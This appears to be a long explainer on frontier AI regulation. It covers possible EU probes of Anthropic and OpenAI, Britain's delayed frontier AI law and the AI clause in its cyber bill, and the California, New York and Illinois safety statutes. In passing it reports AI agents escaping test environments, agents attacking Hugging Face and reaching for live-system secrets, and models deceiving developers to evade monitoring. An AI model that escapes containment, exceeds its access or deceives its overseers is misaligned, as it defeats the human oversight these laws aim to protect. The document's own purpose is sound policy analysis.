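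Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, it has not fined any developer under Chapter V.

### Does the Act apply during testing?

The companies' best defence may be that these incidents happened during tests. The Act exempts research before release, and some lawyers conclude that the Commission therefore has no authority over what happens in a laboratory. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the exemption more narrowly, saying the Commission would not apply the rules during testing itself but would apply them once a model escaped from its test environment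 and affected the EU market.

The text partly supports both sides. Article 55 explicitly includes risks that come from a model's development, and a company may have to notify the Commission of a model before training is complete. These provisions would make little sense if a developer had no obligations until release. But Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and an unreleased research model may not legally be a general-purpose model. The official's reading avoids that problem in practice, but the definition depends on what a company uses the model for and when it releases it, and does not mention escapes.

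The defence is also weaker if the company had already released the model when it ran the test, because the exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market. The Commission could then ask whether the developer had properly assessed the risk of testing the model with internet access. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

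Anthropic's breaches happened during cybersecurity evaluations, and Article 55 requires developers to carry out adversarial testing. If the Commission harshly punishes a company for an accident during a test, others might test less ambitiously. The Commission can reduce this risk by focusing on how well a company isolates its models, as Virkkunen's questions do.

### Pressure from both sides

The American government objects to the EU's digital rules in general. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably provoke a similar response.

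Campaigners worry more that the Commission will be too timid. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In a November open letter, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders to use every available power, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The groups also see a practical weakness in Chapter V, because its most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Developers report their own training compute and run most of their own evaluations, so the groups want the EU to build the capacity to check both.

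These groups are asking the Commission to enforce Chapter V as it stands, and the Commission could do much of what they want without an amendment. It can also change the compute threshold without a new act of Parliament and Council, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists that threshold as under review.

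## Why has the United Kingdom promised a frontier AI law and not passed one?

The British government has promised since 2024 to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models, but as of early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do so. Many of the developers that the European Commission now oversees also offer their models in Britain, where the AI Security Institute (AISI) can test those models only if the companies agree. The closest Britain has come to a frontier AI law is a clause on AI agents in a cybersecurity bill, which Parliament is still considering.

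### Two years of postponements

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most powerful models, so that AI would be developed and used safely. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the pledge and urges the government to keep it. The pledge was for compulsory rules covering only a few developers, but it did not specify what those developers would have to do.

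The promise became vaguer within weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws in that parliamentary session, the government undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The legislation was still meant to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", but none of the 40 or so bills announced that day was an AI bill.

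In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had hoped to publish that bill before Christmas but had put it off until at least the summer. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill covering copyright as well as safety. In December 2025 LabourList blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of a bill. The next session opened in May 2026, and the government again introduced no frontier AI bill. It did carry over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it reintroduced on 14 May, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The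 plan for compulsory tests had lapsed by the time Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July.

In 2026 the government also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was responsible for the plan, and the cyber bill moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, as Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The AI bill had stalled long before this reorganisation, but several departments now share responsibility for AI and none has an obvious duty to write the law. Burnham has tried to compensate by giving Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table and setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair.

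### Growth and Washington

Ministers have never announced that they were abandoning the manifesto pledge, so their reasons have to be inferred from speeches, leaks and what they did instead. The reason they have stated most openly is economic growth. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and said he hoped AI would end a decade of slow growth (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In the same speech, he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

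The evidence that the institute's new name marked a retreat from safety is weak. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its existing work would not change and that its scientists were studying threats to human control, among other things. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy, so the government was now seeking investment and help from one of the few companies it had promised to regulate.

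A law would not necessarily have slowed Britain's growth. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, using estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those gains come from businesses using AI, whereas the promised law would have applied to the companies that develop it. Kyle told his Munich audience that businesses will use AI only if they can trust it. The committee agrees, and concludes from this that Britain needs more law.

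A frontier law could still slow adoption indirectly, if developers released their models later in Britain or not at all. Smith (2026) makes this argument in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, citing a study of delayed releases. She points out that Britain has no general-purpose model developers of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones. This is a serious objection to unusual or slow British requirements, such as a long wait for official tests. It is much weaker against duties that the same companies already meet elsewhere, since a developer that has published a safety framework for California could easily send the same document to the British government.

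A second reason is the wish to stay close to the United States. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration. No minister gave that explanation in public, but Britain did have an incentive to stay aligned. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with their developers and the US government. If Britain needs American goodwill even for voluntary access to models, it has a reason to avoid a law that the US government dislikes.

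That reason was stronger in early 2025 than it is now. The Trump administration has since started its own early-access scheme, so a British request to see a model before release no longer looks hostile to American policy. A power to fine an American company or block its product would probably still cause a quarrel, as the EU has found.

### Copyright as an obstacle and as an excuse

Copyright also delayed the bill. In December 2024 the government proposed to let developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected, and in 2025 the House of Lords, led by Baroness Kidron, repeatedly held up a separate data bill to demand more protection for them. When Kyle decided to cover copyright and safety in one AI bill, he tied the rules on catastrophic risk to a dispute over who should pay for training data. Britain could have limited its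 bill to safety, as California did with SB 53, though the EU's AI Act covers both subjects.

By the autumn of 2026, Narayan was citing copyright law as a reason Britain did not need a bill at all. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that at the Labour Party conference he claimed Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. He said Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

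John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model in Britain on material that it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime.

The bigger weakness in Narayan's argument is that his supposed ban doesn't apply when a company trains a model abroad and offers it to British customers, which is how almost all frontier models reach Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image-generating model, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain. Narayan's point about energy and data centres also fails because models can be trained abroad, and the government is trying to make it out of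 date by investing in AI infrastructure across the country.

Narayan soon sounded more open to legislation. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said on 12 October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", though it would not "look to law alone". He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because nobody could enforce them. Things began to improve in 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws.

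It is a good argument for funding AISI, but it does not show that AISI can manage without a statute. The Factory Act of 1833 created factory inspectors and gave them the right to enter mills. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, but they have no such right.

### What AISI can do without legal powers

The government set up AISI in 2023 as a research organisation inside a department, and no act of Parliament defines its role. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology no longer existed by 30 November 2026, but AISI's website still listed AISI as part of it on that date. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises AISI's work but notes that it "is not a regulator". Because companies cooperate voluntarily, AISI may not see a model before release or hear about an incident, and a company may not act if AISI judges its model to be more dangerous than the company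 does.

The problem became public in September, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The reply does not contradict the report, since one company can cooperate on one model while another withholds a different one. Without a right of access, AISI can only ask again when a company refuses, though its October evaluations suggest that companies often agree.

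Several politicians want to establish AISI in law but disagree about its role. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the cyber bill on statutory powers for the institute. LabourList suggests making AISI the regulator for a law that would ban developing superintelligence. The committee would keep AISI as a scientific adviser and set up a separate regulator to enforce the rules.

If AISI could punish companies as well as test their models, companies might speak to it less freely, and its researchers would have to spend time on enforcement. A separate regulator would avoid these problems, but it would have to hire from the same small group of experts or rely on AISI for almost every technical judgement. The EU put evaluation and supervision together in its AI Office, so Britain will be able to see how well that works before it decides.

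### The AI clause in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules from 2018 that require essential services, such as hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, to protect their computer systems. It extends those rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill was never meant to regulate AI developers, but Parliament argued about AI law mainly in debates on it because it was the bill available.

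Members began trying to add AI to it in the spring. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported him. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, but could have challenged a shutdown order in the High Court. The government did not endorse the proposal.

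Peers took it up after the summer's incidents. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power, which he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported it but said that it solved only half the problem, because Britain relies so heavily on foreign technology. He sells a domestic alternative, but his point holds, because a British minister's power to switch off data centres does not extend to those abroad.

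Other peers tried to bring AI companies under the bill's ordinary rules. In an amendment published by UK Parliament, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill covers. They used a probing amendment, a way for members to make ministers explain a bill, to find out whether it already covered AI agents and large language models. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience, arguing that the bill covers only 12 sectors and leaves out too much of the economy. The government rejected a single regulator, Mondaq reports, though it proposed 64 amendments of its own.

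On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that it would explore using the bill to deal with AI systems that escape human control, and would look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses. The government tabled its AI clause in the Lords on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives the official purpose as understanding how cyber incidents involving AI occur and stopping them from happening again. Ministers would consult industry and then set the details in regulations made under the act.

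Smith writes that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refuse. The government could do this by treating a developer as a "critical supplier". A developer could come under the bill if a power company used its model, or a product built on its open-weight model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower clause, which lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

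Both have a stake in the argument. Smith warned against the clause before the Lords debated it, and Miller runs a company that monitors AI agents and wants stricter rules. They may also be describing different parts of the same power, since officials who investigate an incident may need to inspect a company and test its model, and the company may well be foreign. They disagree mainly about whether an incident must happen before officials can use the power.

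Miller is probably right on that question. The words he quotes describe a cause of incidents, and the official purpose is to learn from incidents that have happened. If so, the clause does not let the government examine a model before release, which Kyle's plan would have allowed. Smith's warning about breadth is still reasonable, because later regulations could set the scope of an investigation and whom it covers, and Parliament usually gives regulations much less scrutiny than bills.

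MPs debated the bill again in late November, after the Lords had added the clause. Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of an incident that the clause would cover. He replied that he might have to write to her, though a government that wants a new power ought to be able to give an example of its use. Miller adds that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. He describes an agent at his own company that tried to fetch secrets from its live systems before the company's defences stopped it. Nothing was lost, so the bill would not have required anyone to tell the government. A record of such failures could give officials warning before a serious attack, and the Cabinet Office had said in October that it wanted such a record.

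Even on Smith's reading, the clause would not be the law Labour promised. The manifesto promised to cover the companies that build the most powerful models, while the cyber bill would cover them only if an essential service depends on their products or an agent has caused an incident. A developer could therefore train and test a dangerous new model without being covered. If the clause applies only to incidents that affect the services in the bill, it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which Miller says many people see as the reason the clause was added.

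The bill had not become law by early December. In its statement on Burnham's evidence to MPs, 10 Downing Street said that the government "will pass" the bill and would table another amendment committing the government to review whether the new rules should cover its own services. That promise followed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the attackers had probably used AI tools.

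### What Parliament's committees want

Two parliamentary committees have asked for an AI statute. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which focuses on frontier AI. Labour MPs hold seven of that committee's 11 seats, including the chair, so the government is under pressure from its own MPs.

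Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models. But SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reports that the companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee found ten gaps in the British arrangements and wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to help fill them.

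| What Britain lacks | What the committee proposes |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk | Ministers set the limits, with technical evidence from AISI. |
| A legal right of access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access. |
| Independent checks on safety claims | A new regulator can require them. |
| Controls on training, testing and internal use | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing. |
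| Safety evidence before release | Developers submit assessments for independent scrutiny, and repeat them after major changes. |
| Compulsory incident reports | Developers report incidents and near misses. |
| A power to stop unsafe systems | The regulator can delay or forbid a release and suspend a service. |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger protection applies before a model's weights become public. |
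| Clear liability and compensation | The law states who is responsible along the supply chain and how victims obtain redress. |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff get protected channels for raising concerns. |

This would be a much stronger law than California's SB 53, because a British regulator could stop a company from training or releasing a model. The committee also wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide how much risk is acceptable. In California, and largely in the EU, the developer makes that decision first.

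The power to pause training goes furthest and would be the hardest to use. The committee notes that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Britain could order a pause only for training inside the country, or make compliance a condition of selling there. A large developer might accept that condition or decide that the British market was not worth a delay to its next model. The powers over release and access look more useful, because they apply to products that British customers buy.

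A select committee can make recommendations, but it cannot force ministers to introduce a bill. By convention the government replies to a committee's report within two months, so its answer should arrive by mid-January 2027. The human rights committee's call is not binding either.

### AISI's letter and Burnham's guardrails

AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Full self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", they wrote (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee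 it, but called this highly uncertain. They also saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

Part of the concern rests on AISI's measurements of the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length was once doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in less than five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. Rapid progress on cyber tasks does not show that AI can run a whole research programme without people, which may be why the directors stressed their uncertainty. The letter also has no legal effect, because AISI can only advise the Prime Minister and ministers decide whether to legislate.

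Burnham cited the letter on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister. He called for international agreement on four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street set out:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
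3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and AISI is to publish details of possible international standards before the group's next meeting in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

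Britain has good reasons to prefer an international agreement. It cannot control what companies do in California or Beijing, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* quotes Ben Lake, who led a Commons debate on AI risks on 19 November, as saying that AI systems "do not respect national borders". But the G20 works by consensus, so the Trump administration would have to agree, and Burnham would be asking it to accept much more than it refused in Paris in 2025.

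The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. Even a successful compact would not by itself bind companies in Britain, because G20 declarations are usually political statements, and under British law even a formal treaty changes people's legal duties only after Parliament passes an act. The government will still need a statute if it is serious about the guardrails.

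Britain could also legislate first and use its own law as a model for the compact. Three of the four guardrails match gaps that the business committee had identified at home less than two weeks earlier: powers to step in, compulsory incident reports and independent checks. Burnham is asking other countries to agree to measures that Britain does not yet require of any developer. According to SCL, the committee had already warned that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, and it could do that without waiting for the G20.

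Burnham set no such condition in his statement and did not promise a frontier AI bill. The only bill he promised to pass was the one on cybersecurity.

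## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest frontier AI developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, follow that plan and tell the state about serious incidents. Illinois will also require them to hire outside auditors from 2028. None of the three laws sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be. California's legislature tried to set one in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill.

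### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) covered models that were very expensive to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, undergo an independent audit every year.

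The bill's most important rule would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation and, if it had caused harm, to impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million.

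Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting in part that it selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. A court could have ruled under SB 1047 that a model was too dangerous to release, but SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, leaves that judgement to the developer. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) understates this change by describing SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

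### The expert report and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise the state on what to do instead. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents and independent evaluation of models. It did not endorse any particular bill.

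Wiener was already working on SB 53, which at first dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. After the report, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. According to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, and the Assembly made the last major amendments on 5 September.

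The legislature cites the experts twice in the act's findings, which AGORA reproduces. It also explains there that voluntary promises were not enough because the major developers already published safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. SB 53 therefore makes an existing industry practice compulsory. It leaves out most of what the experts said about independent evaluation, which California addressed a year later in a separate law.

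### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
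2. It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

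This definition excludes most of the harm that people now attribute to AI, such as biased hiring decisions or one person's suicide after a chatbot encouraged it. It would also exclude a million small frauds, even if they cost more than $1 billion together, because the damage has to come from a single incident. Legislators can address these harms in other laws, but a developer could comply with SB 53 without considering any of them.

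### What SB 53 requires

Some of the duties in SB 53 apply to every frontier developer, and others only to "large" ones, which the act identifies by revenue. Only large developers need a safety framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting and testing the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
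- reducing the risks it finds
- reviewing those measures before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outside experts to assess the risks and the safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft
- identifying and responding to serious incidents
- making sure that its staff carry out the framework
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

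The company sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards itself. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons. A company could therefore weaken its framework and release a model under the new version before publishing the change or explaining it.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer only has to give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, along with a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far it involved outside evaluators, and what else it did under its framework. It can put all of this in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model.

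Companies may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full versions for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

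All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights and a person dies or is injured as a result
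- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Three of these require actual harm, so the act gives the state little warning of a disaster. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not count until somebody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might not count either, since it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The act exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but that exemption would probably not apply because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills.

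The public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but cannot use the state's public records law to read the reports. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of the reports without names.

Large developers must send the same office summaries of their internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that hasn't done an assessment doesn't have to send a summary. The framework limits this loophole, because it must describe how the company assesses risks from internal use, and the company must follow it.

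SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not silence or punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that it has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and show the reports every quarter to directors and officers, except those the report accuses.

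These rights are stronger than the rest of the act because employees can enforce them without waiting for the state. An employee who sues only has to show that whistleblowing probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

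A large developer that fails to publish a document or report an incident, makes a forbidden statement, or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company it applies to, while the EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't, an omission that New York and Illinois copied.

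Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to find out whether companies comply. The group was campaigning against using SB 53 as a national model, but its criticism is fair. The act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports it receives, but gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model.

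### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a stronger bill than SB 53. Like SB 1047, it would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

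She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the original article with one that follows California's act, often word for word, and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the final act also left out the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowered the fines. New York's general labour law still protects employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct, but the state does not require the special reporting channels that California does.

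The framework, transparency report and ban on false statements are nearly the same as in California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter about the framework, which must describe "in detail" how a company handles the ten subjects. It also requires a company to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe so, whichever is earlier. A company needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

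New York's main addition is an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers will share the cost of running it. Each must file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, contacts and main owners, and renew it every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. It can also write rules, including new requirements to report or publish information. In California, only the legislature can make such changes.

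The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a condition that will exclude few commercial models, since most developers have customers in New York.

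### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law based on the same template. The act combines New York's 72-hour deadline, disclosure statement and penalties with whistleblower rules taken largely from California. It leaves out California's special court procedures for whistleblowers, so those who want to sue have to use Illinois's ordinary Whistleblower Act.

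Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the annual audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, it must hire an independent third party every year. The Illinois General Assembly set out how this works:

1. The developer chooses an auditor with experience in using experts on frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
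2. The developer gives the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents that it published with redactions. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
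4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor checks compliance only with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. The auditor will probably still look at how the company handles incidents, because the framework has to cover incident handling and the company has to follow its framework.

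The emergency management agency and the Attorney General can request the report, but the developer may redact it first, so the state may also see less than the auditor does. The act gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted copy. The General Assembly seems to have expected them to obtain one sometimes, since it exempted unredacted reports in their possession from the state's Freedom of Information Act.

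The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties start a year after most of the act. During 2027, large developers must therefore summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require them to have. They will probably use the frameworks they wrote for California. The act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so the first published report may not appear until well after January 2028.

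Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so cities cannot add their own rules. California's SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. All three states may let developers meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal one is at least as strict. Illinois may let developers meet a federal standard in place of the whole act, but only if that standard also requires equivalent audits.

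### Where the three laws differ

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
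| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |

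Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties in each state.

The differences between the laws will matter less to a company than the table suggests, because all three cover the same few developers and define an incident in the same way. From January 2027, a developer that has to tell New York and Illinois about an incident within 72 hours gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California. People outside Illinois will also be able to read the published version of the audit that Illinois requires.

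Lawmakers elsewhere have proposed similar laws. Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, would require large developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual audits.

### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed two bills on auditing on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set the requirements for becoming a designated "independent verification organization" by 1 January 2028. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the companies they assess. Auditors may charge market rates, but their fees may not depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

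The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says the bill puts into law one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert panel. The scheme is expressly voluntary, so developers can operate in California without hiring a verification organization or undergoing an audit. Companies may take part mainly because they could be sued. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit that meets a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

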